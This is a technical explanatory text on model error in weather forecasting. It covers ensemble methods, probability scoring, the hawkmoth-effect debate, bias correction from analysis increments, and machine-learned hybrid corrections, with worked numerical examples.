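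| Reduction in Z500 error, days 1–10 | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, changed state only | 79% | 31% |
| Pangu-Weather, changed state only | 14% | 21% |
| Gap between the models | 64 points | 10 points |

With the gate, the changed state and weights together still reduced GraphCast's error by 75 per cent. Vonich and Hakim infer that the gate moved corrections for GraphCast's own errors out of the state and into the weights.

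The gap narrowed mostly because GraphCast improved less, since Pangu-Weather gained only 7 points. Pangu-Weather's result is also no longer an independent test, because the gate used that model's errors on the same dates to select which changes to keep. On half of the dates, the search without the gate produced a better state for Pangu-Weather if stopped at the right moment. Much of the gate's benefit may therefore come from stopping before the state fits GraphCast too closely. Errors that the two models share can still pass the gate, and both were trained on ERA5.

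The weight changes are not a clean estimate of model error either. On their own, they improved GraphCast's forecasts by 7 per cent on the first day but made them 9 per cent worse on day 5. They worked well only when the starting state was fitted alongside them. They may therefore reflect errors specific to that weather situation, or overfitting, in which a correction matches one stretch of weather but is not valid for any other.

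### Does 30-day shadowing extend the predictability limit?

In the 2025 study, Vonich and Hakim argued that if errors spreading from small scales limited forecasts to two weeks, no starting state should give a skilful forecast after 30 days. They had found starting states that did, so they suggested that large-scale weather is predictable at least that far ahead. They described these forecasts as shadowing the real weather, but used the term more loosely than Orrell did. The forecasts did not stay within a fixed radius of the real weather and only had to stay closer to it than ordinary forecasts did.

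Finding a starting state that reproduces past events does not show that anyone could have predicted them. For example, a simple model doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and drops the whole-number part. It records heads if the number is at least one half before doubling, and tails otherwise. Each result depends only on the next binary digit of the starting number, so one can reproduce any record of 30 coin tosses by choosing the first 30 digits, even though the tosses were unpredictable.

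GraphCast has less freedom than this, because it cannot produce every sequence of weather. For a 32-day forecast, the adjustable starting values also amounted to only 1.6 per cent of the values they had to match. But longer fits needed finer and finer adjustments, as in the coin example, and a small set of adjustable numbers can be enough. In the 2026 experiments, correcting a single weight matrix, with 1,536 adjustable numbers, reduced the error at day 10 by 71 per cent.

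When Vonich and Hakim fitted a separate weight correction for each day of the forecast, the loss fell by 87 per cent, more than with any fixed correction. Such a flexible correction can more easily fit the details of one stretch of weather. They wrote that this result made them less certain of their earlier view that 30-day shadowing is evidence of a longer predictability limit, and that they could not tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins, even for changes to the starting state alone.

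## What do ensemble forecasts capture when the model is wrong?

An ensemble's spread reflects only the uncertainties that forecasters vary between its members. If they vary only the starting states, the spread shows how initial-condition error grows in the model but leaves out any model error that all the members share. Forecast centres therefore vary the model as well. This widens the ensemble but can still leave it centred on the wrong value.

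### How forecasters perturb the starting state

ECMWF and NCEP introduced operational ensembles in 1992. An ensemble has only a few dozen members, so forecasters cannot try every possible error in the analysis. They look for changes to the analysis that grow quickly or resemble its real errors, because damping removes much of a purely random change.

One method is breeding, which NCEP adopted for its early ensembles. Forecasters run the model from the analysis and from a slightly changed copy of it. After some hours, they shrink the difference between the two runs to its original size, add it to the next analysis and repeat. After several cycles, the difference consists mainly of its fast-growing part.

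ECMWF combines singular vectors with an ensemble of data assimilations. Singular vectors are the small changes that grow most over a set period, such as two days, according to the propagator matrix. The ensemble repeats the assimilation cycle several times with random errors added to the observations, so each repetition produces a slightly different analysis.

### Why all the members can be wrong together

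In the earlier one-variable example, errors grow at 0.35 per day and the model adds error at $m=0.7$ per day, so the error $e$ of each ensemble member changes at the rate $0.35e+0.7$. Subtracting one member's equation from another's removes the 0.7, so the differences between members grow as they would in a perfect model. If the starting error and the starting spread are both 1, a large ensemble develops as follows.

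| Lead time (days) | Spread | RMSE of the ensemble mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 7.3 |

The spread would be the same for any value of $m$. In a more realistic model, the spread itself can also be wrong, as it would be in Bednář and Kantz's one-scale model, which was not sensitive enough to its starting state.

In *Model error and ensemble forecasting*, Orrell checked this account using the earlier shadowing test, where a fine-grid ECMWF model served as the truth. He used a coarser version to run a 50-member ensemble, perturbed in both directions along 25 singular vectors. He measured each member's distance from the coarse model's unperturbed run, a difference that involves no model error, and that run's distance from the truth, which was mostly model error. The square root of the sum of the two squared distances closely matched the members' actual errors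 over four days.

Orrell also proposed a test of whether any weighted average of the members lies within a chosen distance of the analysis. In a US ensemble from 30 October 2001, the Z500 perturbations were about 12 m at the start, and after about 2.5 days no average was within 12 m of the analysis. A perfect model can also fail this test, although Orrell treats failure as a sign of model error. In a system with very many variables, the truth and the members lie in nearly unrelated directions from the centre of the ensemble. Once their distances from the centre are well beyond 12 m, an average of a few members is unlikely to be within 12 m of the truth.

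### The balance between spread and error

A reliable ensemble is one whose members are statistically indistinguishable from the truth. Suppose that on a given day the truth $y$ and the $M$ members $x_1,\dots,x_M$ are independent draws from one distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The ensemble mean $\bar x$ then has variance $\sigma^2/M$, and its expected squared error is

$$\langle(\bar x-y)^2\rangle=\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{M}=\frac{M+1}{M}\,\sigma^2.$$

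The variance of the $M$ members around their mean, calculated with $M-1$ in the denominator, has an expected value of $\sigma^2$. The squared error of the ensemble mean, averaged over many days, should therefore equal the average ensemble variance times $(M+1)/M$. This factor is 1.2 for five members and 1.02 for fifty.

Now let the model shift every member by a bias $b$. The ensemble variance does not change, because the shift cancels when we subtract the ensemble mean, but the squared error becomes

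$$\langle(\bar x-y)^2\rangle=\frac{M+1}{M}\,\sigma^2+b^2.$$

If the shift varies with the weather, $b^2$ becomes the average of the squared shift, so even a shift that averages zero creates a gap between ensemble spread and forecast error. Too little variation in the starting states and errors in the observations used to check the forecasts also create this gap, so it does not prove that the model is at fault.

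Suppose 50 members forecast a temperature whose true uncertainty is $\sigma=2$ °C, and the model is 1.5 °C too warm. The ensemble variance is 4, so if the ensemble were reliable, the expected squared error of its mean would be $1.02\times4=4.08$. The bias raises it to 6.33. Adding random variation to the members until their spread is 2.5 °C raises the variance to 6.25 and the squared error to 6.375. Spread and error now match as they would in a reliable ensemble, since $1.02\times6.25=6.375$, but the forecasts are still 1.5 °C too warm on average.

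A rank histogram is a more detailed check. It shows how often the observation falls in each position among the ensemble members when they are sorted by value. A reliable ensemble gives a flat histogram, an ensemble that is too narrow gives a U shape, and a constant bias gives a slope. Orrell obtained a U shape from two-day forecasts of a small test system that contained random forcing the model lacked. But a flat histogram does not show that the forecasts are skillful, because weather states drawn at random from the climate would also produce one.

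### Scoring the whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the error of a whole forecast distribution. If $F(x)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $x$, and $y$ is the observed value, then

$$\text{CRPS}=\int\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf 1[x\ge y]\bigr)^2dx=\langle|X-y|\rangle-\tfrac12\langle|X-X'|\rangle,$$

where $\mathbf 1[x\ge y]$ is 1 if $x\ge y$ and 0 otherwise, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower scores are better. With a single forecast the second term vanishes and the score is the absolute error.

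If an ensemble has two members, 10 °C and 14 °C, and the observation is 12 °C, each member misses by 2 °C, so the first term of the CRPS is 2. Two draws from this pair are equal half the time and differ by 4 otherwise, so their average difference is 2 and the second term, which is half of that, is 1. The CRPS is $2-1=1$ °C. A narrower pair, 11 and 13, would score 0.5. If the observation is 16 °C, the wide pair scores 3 and the narrow pair 3.5. A narrower ensemble therefore gets a better score only if it is centred close enough to the observation.

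For the 50-member temperature ensemble, with bell-shaped distributions, the expected scores are:

| Ensemble | Spread (°C) | RMSE of the mean (°C) | CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.46 |
| Biased, with wider spread | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.45 |
| Bias subtracted | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.15 |

Subtracting the 1.5 °C bias improves the CRPS by 21 per cent, while widening the ensemble improves it by only about 1 per cent. If 1.5 °C is instead the typical size of an error that changes unpredictably from day to day, forecasters cannot subtract it, and widening the ensemble is the right response. Widening still improves the average CRPS by only about 1 per cent, but the ensemble no longer understates the risk of a large error.

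### How forecast centres vary the model

The most widely used method has been stochastically perturbed parameterisation tendencies (SPPT). It takes the combined rate at which the parameterisations change temperature, wind and moisture, and multiplies it by $1+r$, where $r$ is a random pattern that averages zero and varies smoothly in space and time. If the parameterisations warm the air by 2 °C per day, a member with $r=0.3$ warms by 2.6 °C per day and one with $r=-0.2$ by 1.6 °C. The perturbations last for hours or longer, so they accumulate in the forecast much as a persistent model error would.

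SPPT works poorly where large effects cancel. If condensation warms the air by 5 °C per day and radiation cools it by the same amount, the combined rate is zero and SPPT adds no perturbation, even though both calculations may be wrong. SPP (stochastically perturbed parameterisations) avoids this by varying uncertain quantities inside the individual formulas, such as the rate at which a rising cloud mixes with the air around it. ECMWF replaced SPPT with SPP in its medium-range ensemble in November 2024.

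Weather models also remove too much kinetic energy near the scale of their grid. In the real atmosphere, some of that energy would have passed to larger motions. Stochastic energy backscatter returns part of the removed energy as random changes to the wind.

Researchers test such a scheme by running the same ensemble with and without it, from the same starting states. In 1999 Roberto Buizza, Martin Miller and Tim Palmer published tests of the forerunner of SPPT, which multiplied the combined rates by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5. It increased the ensemble's spread and improved probability forecasts of rain. A larger spread with the same error of the ensemble mean indicates that the uncertainty is better calibrated, as in the second row of the table above. Only a smaller error of the mean would indicate that the scheme had also moved the forecasts closer to the truth. Random changes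 in a nonlinear model may shift its average toward the truth or away from it. In Nicolis's experiments, added noise made the predicted means worse.

Multi-model ensembles can reduce the bias because some of the errors of different models cancel. Suppose the squared bias of 2.25 in the temperature example consists of 0.81 from a fault common to all models and 1.44 from faults specific to each model. Averaging four models with unrelated individual faults reduces the second part to 0.36, so the typical bias falls from 1.5 to 1.1 °C. Adding more models could not reduce it below 0.9 °C, the bias caused by the common fault. Differences between the models also increase the ensemble's spread.

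In all these methods, someone must choose how large and persistent the perturbations are, or which models to include. Forecasters can adjust those choices until the ensemble's spread matches the error in past forecasts. They can also calibrate the finished ensemble statistically.

### Can a tiny model error ruin a probability forecast?

Philosophers of science disagree about whether ensembles can be trusted at all when a chaotic model has even a slight structural error, meaning that its equations have the wrong form. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues argue in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014) that such an error can make probability forecasts seriously misleading. They call this the hawkmoth effect, a term Erica Thompson coined by analogy with the butterfly effect.

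Their example is a fish population in a pond, measured each week as a fraction $x$ of the largest possible population. The model is the logistic map, $x_{t+1}=u_t$, where $u_t=4x_t(1-x_t)$. The true rule has extra terms, which simplify to

$$x_{t+1}=u_t-0.02\,u_t(1-u_t).$$

After one week, the model's rule and the true rule differ by at most 0.005. Frigg and colleagues ran both from the same 1,024 closely spaced states. The two ensembles overlapped well after two and four weeks but were almost completely separate after eight. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 2,048 different starting ensembles, the model's probabilities after eight weeks agreed with the true ones in only about a quarter of the cases. In almost half, the two distributions were about as far apart as in the first experiment.

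Ordinary chaotic growth can explain the separation. Small errors in the logistic map double each week on average, so a model error of 0.005 reaches 0.64 after seven doublings. The ensemble missed the truth because its starting spread was too small to cover the error the model added. The same failure occurred in the one-variable example, where the model error was much larger.

Frigg and colleagues also used the model to set the odds in an imaginary casino taking bets on the population four weeks ahead, when the two distributions still looked alike. The bettors knew no more than the casino did and staked a tenth of their money on outcomes within a fixed range of odds. In 2,048 trials, most casinos lost their starting capital of £1 million within a few rounds, and none lasted longer than 40. Relying on the model, they had offered very long odds on outcomes that were likely. In one trial setting,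 the casino stopped losing money when it treated every outcome as at least 20 per cent likely. Setting a minimum probability, like widening an ensemble, protects against surprises but does not correct the model.

By weeks 16 and 32 the distributions were similar again, because both had spread across most of the possible range. The forecasts were most misleading at intermediate lead times, after model error had grown large but before the ensemble had lost its information.

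Frigg and colleagues use structural stability to generalise from the pond. A system is structurally stable if any sufficiently small change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its trajectories the same, apart from a continuous stretching of the space of states. In 1966 Stephen Smale proved that some systems have no structurally stable system arbitrarily close to them. Frigg and colleagues conclude that people who use nonlinear models for prediction should have to show that their models are stable. They call the step from instability to misleading probabilities plausible but say they know of no rigorous proof.

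Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that this step fails. A system lacks structural stability if arbitrarily small changes can alter the pattern of its trajectories, even if other small changes are harmless. The definition also does not specify how large a forecast error will be or how soon it will appear. They note that the solar system is structurally unstable, yet astronomers predict it very well. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, defends the relevance of stability to climate models but agrees that Smale's theorem leaves room for whole classes of stable models.

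The pond is also a poor illustration of the theorem. Nabergall and colleagues point out that the definition behind the theorem covers only rules that can be run backwards, and the logistic map cannot be, since 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84. Even under a broader definition, the example would not show instability. Both rules stretch the interval from 0 to 1 and fold it exactly once onto itself, and a continuous relabelling of the states turns one rule into the other. The two systems therefore behave the same way qualitatively, even though the forecasts separated.

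Their other main objection is to how Frigg and colleagues measure closeness. Adding a small enough multiple of any bounded function to a model keeps the largest one-step error small, so "close" models include some that soon diverge and others that never do. This is a good reason not to treat the pond as typical. They also say that the pond's extra terms only look small because large terms cancel between 0 and 1. This objection is less convincing because the population never leaves that range. The slopes of the two rules are as large as 4 but differ by at most 0.08, so the rules are close by a stricter measure too.

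Nabergall and colleagues accept that model error sometimes matters more than initial-condition error, and give Hurricane Sandy in 2012 as an example. Seven to ten days ahead, ECMWF's ensemble accurately predicted landfall near New York, while NCEP's predicted that the storm would head out to sea. One centre's ensemble can therefore miss an outcome that another's predicts, but this case alone doesn't show that the models caused the difference, because the two centres also started from different analyses.

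Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, also consider most of the general claims overstated and argue that the pond analogy fails for much of climate modelling. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject the criticisms. They restate the claim for structurally unstable models, where they say structural error limits probability forecasts in principle. It is very hard to establish whether a given weather or climate model is unstable in this sense, and knowing that it is or isn't would still not give the size of its errors.

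Dethier (2021), in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, argues that the dispute focuses on the wrong property, because growing errors matter only if they become too large for the forecast's purpose within the forecast period. Small errors in forecasts of the solar system take about five million years to grow by a factor of $e$, so they do not spoil a prediction for next century. A model without chaotic growth can still be useless if its error is too large from the start.

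Forecasters therefore have to measure how much an ensemble misses for each variable and lead time. Frigg and colleagues warn that a forecaster usually cannot tell when a model's probabilities are misleading, but say this may be possible in a system that returns to similar states. Weather forecasters can compare spread with error in thousands of past cases, but nobody has such a record for a projection of the hottest day in London in 2080, one of the uses of climate models that they criticise.

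## Which part of model error can be learned from data?

Forecasters can use the same record of past cases to check an ensemble and to correct the model. A correction trained on this record can capture the part of model error that recurs in similar situations and affects something the observations measure. Most learned corrections start from analysis increments, the adjustments made to a forecast when observations are assimilated, which weather services already store. If a model is too warm and the observations are unbiased, the analyses lower the forecast temperature on average, so the average increment is negative, opposite in sign to the model's bias.

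In 1978 Cecil Leith proposed adding two terms to a model's equations:

$$\frac{d\mathbf x}{dt}=G(\mathbf x)+\mathbf c+L\mathbf x.$$

The constant $\mathbf c$ corrects the bias, and the matrix $L$ corrects errors that vary linearly with the state. Leith chose both to minimise the mean squared tendency error against a reference record. In 1999 Timothy DelSole and Arthur Hou tested the idea on a two-layer, 160-variable model of the atmosphere whose error they had made mainly state-dependent. A constant correction did not improve the forecasts, but a state-dependent one extended their skill as far as observation error allowed.

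*Estimating and Correcting Global Weather Model Error* (Danforth, Kalnay and Miyoshi, 2007) applied the method to two simplified global models, using a reanalysis as the truth. Correcting the average error for the time of year improved the forecasts, but correcting with Leith's full matrix made them worse. For January, one of the models had only 620 six-hour errors from which to estimate how thousands of variables affect one another's errors. A version that needed less computation kept only the main pairs of weather patterns and error patterns. It improved forecasts in regions with large state-dependent errors, though its global effect was small.

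In *Empirical correction of a toy climate model*, applying Leith's correction to the 1963 Lorenz system improved forecasts on average, but the corrected model behaved in a qualitatively different way from the true system.

### What the average increment measures

Using analyses as the truth ignores the model error they contain. Bach (2026), in *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction*, worked out what the increments measure when the analyses share the model's bias. In the simplest case, a matrix $M$ advances the true state from one assimilation cycle to the next, apart from random noise. The forecast model uses the same matrix but adds a constant error $\mathbf b$ at every step. The analysis is

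$$\mathbf x^a=\mathbf x^f+K(\mathbf y-H\mathbf x^f),$$

where $\mathbf x^f$ is the short forecast, $\mathbf y$ the observations, and $H$ the matrix that converts a state into observed quantities. $K$ sets how strongly the observations change the forecast, and its calculation assumes an unbiased model.

The analysis multiplies the average forecast error by $I-KH$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The next forecast multiplies the result by $M$ and adds $\mathbf b$ again. Over many cycles the average error settles at

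$$\mathbf b^*=\bigl(I-M(I-KH)\bigr)^{-1}\mathbf b,$$

and the average increment at $-KH\mathbf b^*$.

If a model of a single temperature has $M=0.9$, $K=0.5$ and $H=1$ and adds 1 °C too much at each step, its first forecast is 1 °C too warm. The analysis halves this error, so the next forecast is $0.9\times0.5+1=1.45$ °C too warm. The next two are 1.65 and 1.74 °C too warm, and the error settles at 1.82 °C. The average increment is then −0.91 °C, half the forecast error with its sign reversed. Its size is close to the 1 °C error that the model adds per step, although the analyses are still 0.91 °C too warm.

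Adding the average increment to every later forecast step leaves 9 per cent of the original error. If the forecaster then reruns the assimilation with the corrected model and repeats the procedure, less than 1 per cent remains.

| Corrections applied | Error added per step (°C) | Average forecast error (°C) | Average increment (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.82 | −0.91 |
| One | 0.091 | 0.165 | −0.083 |
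| Two | 0.008 | 0.015 | −0.008 |

The first correction removes less of the error when the observations have little weight. With $K=0.1$ instead of 0.5, it leaves 47 per cent of the error. Bach proved that, in this linear setting, repeating the correction always removes the average difference between forecasts and observations. A scheme Dee published in 2005 updates the correction after every cycle instead of after a whole run, and it reaches the same result if it converges.

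Individual increments are noisy, because they also correct random forecast errors and contain part of the observation error. If the observation error in the example has a standard deviation of 1 °C, the increments scatter by 0.7 °C around their average. If the model adds only 0.1 °C per step, the average increment is −0.09 °C, and its uncertainty is still 0.07 °C after 100 cycles. After 10,000 cycles, or about seven years of six-hourly analyses, the uncertainty is 0.007 °C. Estimating a constant correction uses the whole record, but estimating a state-dependent correction requires dividing the record among many kinds of weather.

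### Biases that the observations cannot reveal

Some biases cannot be detected from observations. Suppose a simple climate has one air temperature, which forecasters observe, and one ocean temperature, which they don't. At each step, the air keeps 0.9 of its departure from normal and gains 0.1 of the ocean's, while the ocean keeps 0.8 of its own. A model adds 0.2 °C too much to the ocean at each step and 0.1 °C too little to the air. Its ocean settles at 1 °C too warm, which would warm the air by 0.1 °C per step, but the error in the air cancels this exactly, so the model's air temperature stays right.

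Let $\mathbf z$ be a constant shift of the state that does not affect the observed quantities, so $H\mathbf z=0$. A model with the bias $(I-M)\mathbf z$ reproduces the true trajectory shifted by $\mathbf z$, so its observed quantities match those of the true system. For linear dynamics, Bach showed that no method can detect such a bias from the observations alone, however long the record is.

Some errors in unobserved variables can still be detected. If the model's only fault is the extra 0.2 °C in the ocean, its air becomes too warm compared with the observations. But the mismatch would be the same if the model instead added 0.1 °C per step to the air. A correction could therefore fix the air temperature forecasts without identifying which part of the model was wrong.

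In a test with four variables, where each observation was the sum of two of them, the first correction removed about 84 per cent of the bias in the observed sums. After three corrections, only sampling noise remained in those sums. The bias in the full state fell sharply at first, then stayed at 0.39, close to the predicted limit of 0.38.

Nonlinear dynamics can expose some of these hidden biases, because they make the effect of a constant shift vary with the state. But when Bach repeated the test on Lorenz's ring of weather variables, observing every second variable, the correction removed nearly all the bias in the observed variables and again left some in the unobserved ones.

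A biased instrument can also make a perfect model look wrong, as the aircraft thermometers did earlier. If the thermometer in the one-temperature example reads 1 °C too high, a perfect model's forecasts settle at 0.82 °C too warm, and the average increment is +0.09 °C. Repeating the correction raises the added warming to 0.1 °C per step. The forecasts are then 1 °C too warm and match the thermometer's readings, so the average increment is zero. Only an independent, unbiased instrument could reveal the error.

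### Errors that depend on the state

When model error varies with the state, the average increment reflects only the error's average over the analysed states. If that average is zero, as it is for the error $0.1X$ in the Lorenz model, a constant correction removes none of the error. DelSole and Hou's constant correction failed in a similar case.

A constant correction can also increase the average forecast error. In the single-temperature example, suppose the model error is $Bx+c$, where $x$ is the departure from normal. With $K=0.5$ and $B=0.7$, the average forecast error settles at $5c$ and the average increment at $-2.5c$. Most of this increment comes from the term $Bx$, which amplifies any average error already in the analyses. Adding the increment as a constant correction changes the constant part of the model error from $c$ to $-1.5c$, and the average forecast error from $5c$ to $-7.5c$.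 Each repetition multiplies the average forecast error by $-1.5$.

A $B$ of 0.7 is an extreme error, because the model then multiplies departures from normal by 1.6 per step instead of the correct 0.9. If the observations have less weight, a constant correction increases the bias at a smaller $B$. With $K=0.1$, it does so once $B$ exceeds about 0.16.

Researchers can instead predict each increment from the forecast state, usually with a neural network. In offline training, they fit the network to stored forecasts and increments without running the forecast model. Online training runs the forecast model inside the training loop, which takes more computation and often requires the model's derivatives.

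To find out what offline training teaches the network, Bach compared the biased assimilation with an imaginary one that uses the same observations and the same $K$ but a perfect model. Let $\boldsymbol\Delta_i$ be the difference between their forecasts at cycle $i$. For linear dynamics,

$$\boldsymbol\Delta_{i+1}=M(I-KH)\boldsymbol\Delta_i+\mathbf b(\mathbf x^a_i),\qquad \text{increment}_i=-KH\boldsymbol\Delta_i+\mathbf v_i.$$

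Here $\mathbf v_i$ is the increment that the perfect model would have had. It is random and unrelated to the forecast, so a network fitted to enough cases averages it out. This leaves $-KH\boldsymbol\Delta_i$, where $\boldsymbol\Delta_i$ combines the model error of the latest step with those of earlier steps.

In the one-temperature example, if the last three model errors were $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$, starting with the latest, this part of the increment is

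$$-0.5\,(b_1+0.45\,b_2+0.20\,b_3+\dots).$$

A model error that stays the same for many cycles appears at 91 per cent of its size, but one that changes sign every cycle appears at only 34 per cent because successive errors partly cancel. The network therefore learns slowly varying errors, such as those that follow the seasons, more fully than fast ones. In a nonlinear system, the perfect model's increments may also depend on the forecast state, and a network then learns this dependence too, although it is not model error.

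Bach tested the theory on a ring of 20 weather variables, using 30,000 assimilation cycles. The model error in each variable was the same sine function of that variable's value. It changed a variable by at most 3 per time unit, compared with a constant forcing of 8. A small network learned to predict each observed variable's increment from its forecast. The first correction closely matched the filtered error that the theory predicts, rather than the true model error with its sign reversed. Bach then reran the assimilation with the corrected model, retrained the network on the new increments plus the existing correction, and repeated the process. After three iterations, the learned correction was closer to the true error and the analysis bias in the observed variables had fallen about fivefold.

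This error was easy to learn because it had the same form everywhere and depended only on the variable it affected. The fivefold reduction is in the time-average error of the analyses, which is weak evidence about the error of a single forecast. It is not known whether the iterations converge in general.

### Hybrid models in small chaotic systems

Experiments with a known truth can also test learned corrections in forecasts. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Chaotic Processes* (2018), Pathak, Wikner and colleagues built a hybrid model, which combines a physical model with a learned component that acts while the model runs. The learned component was a reservoir computer, a network whose many internal connections are random and fixed. At each step, the network receives the current state and the physical model's forecast for the next step. Training uses linear regression on past data to fit only the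 output weights, which combine the network's state with the physical forecast.

Forecast length here is the time until the error reaches 40 per cent of the typical size of the state. It is measured in Lyapunov times, where one Lyapunov time, $1/\lambda$, is the time in which a small error grows on average by a factor of $e$. In the test on the 1963 Lorenz system, the physical model's parameter $r$ was 5 per cent too high. A hybrid of this model and a network of 50 units forecast about as far ahead as a network of 500 units alone. In one example, a hybrid with 500 units lasted about 12 Lyapunov times.

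The second test used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which is chaotic in space and time, on 64 grid points. One coefficient of the physical model was 10 per cent too high. Forecasts from the physical model alone and from a 500-unit network alone failed within a fraction of a Lyapunov time, but forecasts from the two combined lasted for about 4 Lyapunov times. A poor model can therefore contain information that a network would need far more data or computation to learn.

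These hybrids were trained on noise-free records of every variable, and each had to correct for a single wrong coefficient. *Using Data Assimilation to Train a Hybrid Forecast System* (2021) extended the approach to partial measurements, using data assimilation to fill in the missing variables.

Levine and Stuart (2021), in *A Framework for Machine Learning of Model Error in Dynamical Systems*, also found that learning a correction took less data than learning the whole system. For corrections that are a weighted sum of fixed functions, they proved that the extra mean squared error from using a finite record of length $T$ is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, so halving this bound takes a record four times as long. The bound is also smaller when there is less error to learn, so a good physical model helps. In their Lorenz experiments, learning a correction lost its advantage when the physical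 model was so wrong that the correction had to be larger than the model's own tendencies.

### Correcting the equations or the finished step

A hybrid can add its correction to the model's tendencies, which are its rates of change, or to the state after a whole forecast step. Correcting the finished step is easier to program, but the correction then has to represent everything the error did during the step. Suppose the true state grows by $0.1x^2$ in each short step and the model predicts no change. The missing tendency is a single term. After two short steps, the true state is

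$$x+0.2x^2+0.02x^3+0.001x^4,$$

so a correction applied after both steps needs three terms. Half of that correction is also not quite right after the first step, and data assimilation may have observations to compare with the forecast at that moment.

*A comparison of combined data assimilation and machine learning methods* (Farchi, Laloyaux and colleagues, 2021) compares correcting the model's state after each whole step with correcting its tendencies, using a system of 36 slow and 360 fast variables. The physical model contained only the slow variables and used a time step ten times as long. The whole-step network had 4,001 parameters, and the tendency networks had 113 each. With training on true states, a tendency correction fitted to a single pair of states was more accurate than the whole-step correction fitted to the largest data set. The small network could learn from so little data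 because it applied the same rule to all 36 slow variables.

True states are not available for the real atmosphere. When Farchi and colleagues instead trained the networks on analyses made from noisy observations with the uncorrected model, all the corrections still improved the forecasts, but by much less than when trained on true states. With this training, tendency and whole-step corrections were about equally accurate over long forecasts. In data assimilation, tendency corrections remained clearly better, mainly because using the whole-step correction required assuming that errors grow in proportion to time within a step.

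Another experiment used a form of 4D-Var that adjusted the network and the starting state together whenever new observations arrived. After 128 to 256 assimilation windows, this online training had produced a more accurate model than training on the stored analyses. With a linear network, the model eventually became almost as accurate as one trained on true states. The noisy observations therefore contained nearly all the information this network could use, and much of it had been lost in analyses made with the imperfect model. But the method needs derivatives of the physical model, and it succeeded only with careful tuning of how far the network could change in each window.

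### When a correction needs memory

The corrections so far use only the current state. That may not be enough if the error comes from variables the model leaves out. Write the true system as

$$\frac{d\mathbf x}{dt}=G(\mathbf x)+\mathbf m(\mathbf x,\mathbf y),\qquad \frac{d\mathbf y}{dt}=\frac1\varepsilon\,\mathbf h(\mathbf x,\mathbf y),$$

where $\mathbf x$ contains the model's variables, $\mathbf y$ the missing ones, and $\mathbf m$ is the correction the model needs. If $\varepsilon$ is very small, $\mathbf y$ changes so fast that its fluctuations average out before $\mathbf x$ has moved much. The average effect then usually depends only on the current $\mathbf x$. If $\varepsilon$ is larger, the missing variables still reflect what $\mathbf x$ was doing some time ago, so the right correction depends on the past.

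Levine and Stuart varied $\varepsilon$ in a system of nine slow variables, each with eight fast ones. Corrections without memory worked well when the fast variables were much faster. At $\varepsilon=1/2$, they still reproduced the slow variables' long-term distribution quite well but improved forecasts much less. The remaining error drifted slowly at this value instead of fluctuating rapidly, so it could accumulate during a forecast.

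A recurrent network can supply memory through hidden variables that it updates at each step. Levine and Stuart proved that such a network can approximate the effect of the missing variables as closely as desired for a limited time, if its hidden variables start from suitable values. In a test on the 1963 Lorenz system with noisy observations of $X$ alone, a learned model with two hidden variables forecast $X$ for about 3 time units. For the system with $\varepsilon=1/2$, a larger model reproduced the long-term statistics better than the corrections without memory, but it became unstable in runs longer than 500 time units.

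Memory introduces another source of initial-condition error, because nobody observes the hidden variables. Forecasters must first run the network alongside recent observations until its hidden state fits them. To show how much this error matters, Levine and Stuart rewrote the Lorenz equations exactly, with the product $XY$ as a fourth variable. Forecasts stayed accurate for up to 12 time units when this variable started at the right value, but for only 8 when its starting value was off by 1. Even with the right starting value, small numerical errors built up until the model's state stopped changing.

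### What no learned correction can supply

The missing variables can also affect the same resolved state in different ways. Let $\bar{\mathbf m}(\mathbf x)$ be the average of the needed correction over all cases with the resolved state $\mathbf x$. For any learned correction $\mathbf f(\mathbf x)$,

$$\langle|\mathbf m-\mathbf f(\mathbf x)|^2\rangle=\langle|\mathbf m-\bar{\mathbf m}(\mathbf x)|^2\rangle+\langle|\bar{\mathbf m}(\mathbf x)-\mathbf f(\mathbf x)|^2\rangle.$$

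More data and a more flexible network can reduce the second term, but not the first.

Suppose a model leaves out clouds that warm the air by 1 °C per day in half of all cases and by 3 °C per day in the other half, and nothing in the resolved state distinguishes the two. The best correction adds 2 °C per day. It reduces the mean squared tendency error from 5 to 1, and a longer training record cannot reduce it further. A correction with memory could do better if the kind of cloud could be inferred from recent weather, but small-scale errors grow within hours, so that information soon becomes useless. A random term can represent the remaining scatter in an ensemble, but it cannot predict which value will occur on a given day.

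A learned correction also cannot remove all of the error in today's starting state. It can reduce the part that the analysis inherits from the model, which is why better tendencies improved the analyses of Farchi and colleagues. The rest depends on the errors and gaps in current observations. Under the 40 per cent criterion of Pathak and colleagues, a perfect model's forecast with a starting error of 1 per cent of the typical size of the state stays valid for about $\ln 40=3.7$ Lyapunov times if the error grows at its average rate. To stay valid for 12 Lyapunov times, it would need a starting error of about 2.5 millionths of that size.

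## Do learned corrections inside a forecast model improve its forecasts?

Learned corrections have improved forecasts from full-scale weather models, typically by a few per cent. They have removed a larger share of the error in climate and sea-ice models, where bias matters more, but one correction melted nearly all the simulated Antarctic sea ice when it was used in a model it did not suit. The largest gains in weather forecasts have come from a different kind of hybrid, which pulls a physical model towards a neural network's forecast.

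### Adding a network's output at each step

In a hybrid model, each time step becomes

$$\mathbf x_{k+1}=I(\mathbf x_k)+F(\mathbf p,\mathbf x_k),$$

where $I$ is the physical model's own step, $F$ is the network's correction and $\mathbf p$ contains the network's weights. The next step starts from the corrected state, so the correction can remove an error before it grows. The physical model also reacts to each correction, and stored data from the uncorrected model cannot show that reaction.

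Researchers usually train $F$ offline on analysis increments, which at ECMWF reflect error accumulated over a 12-hour assimilation window. To correct a single step, they multiply the network's output by the step length divided by 12 hours, which is 1/96 for a 450-second step.

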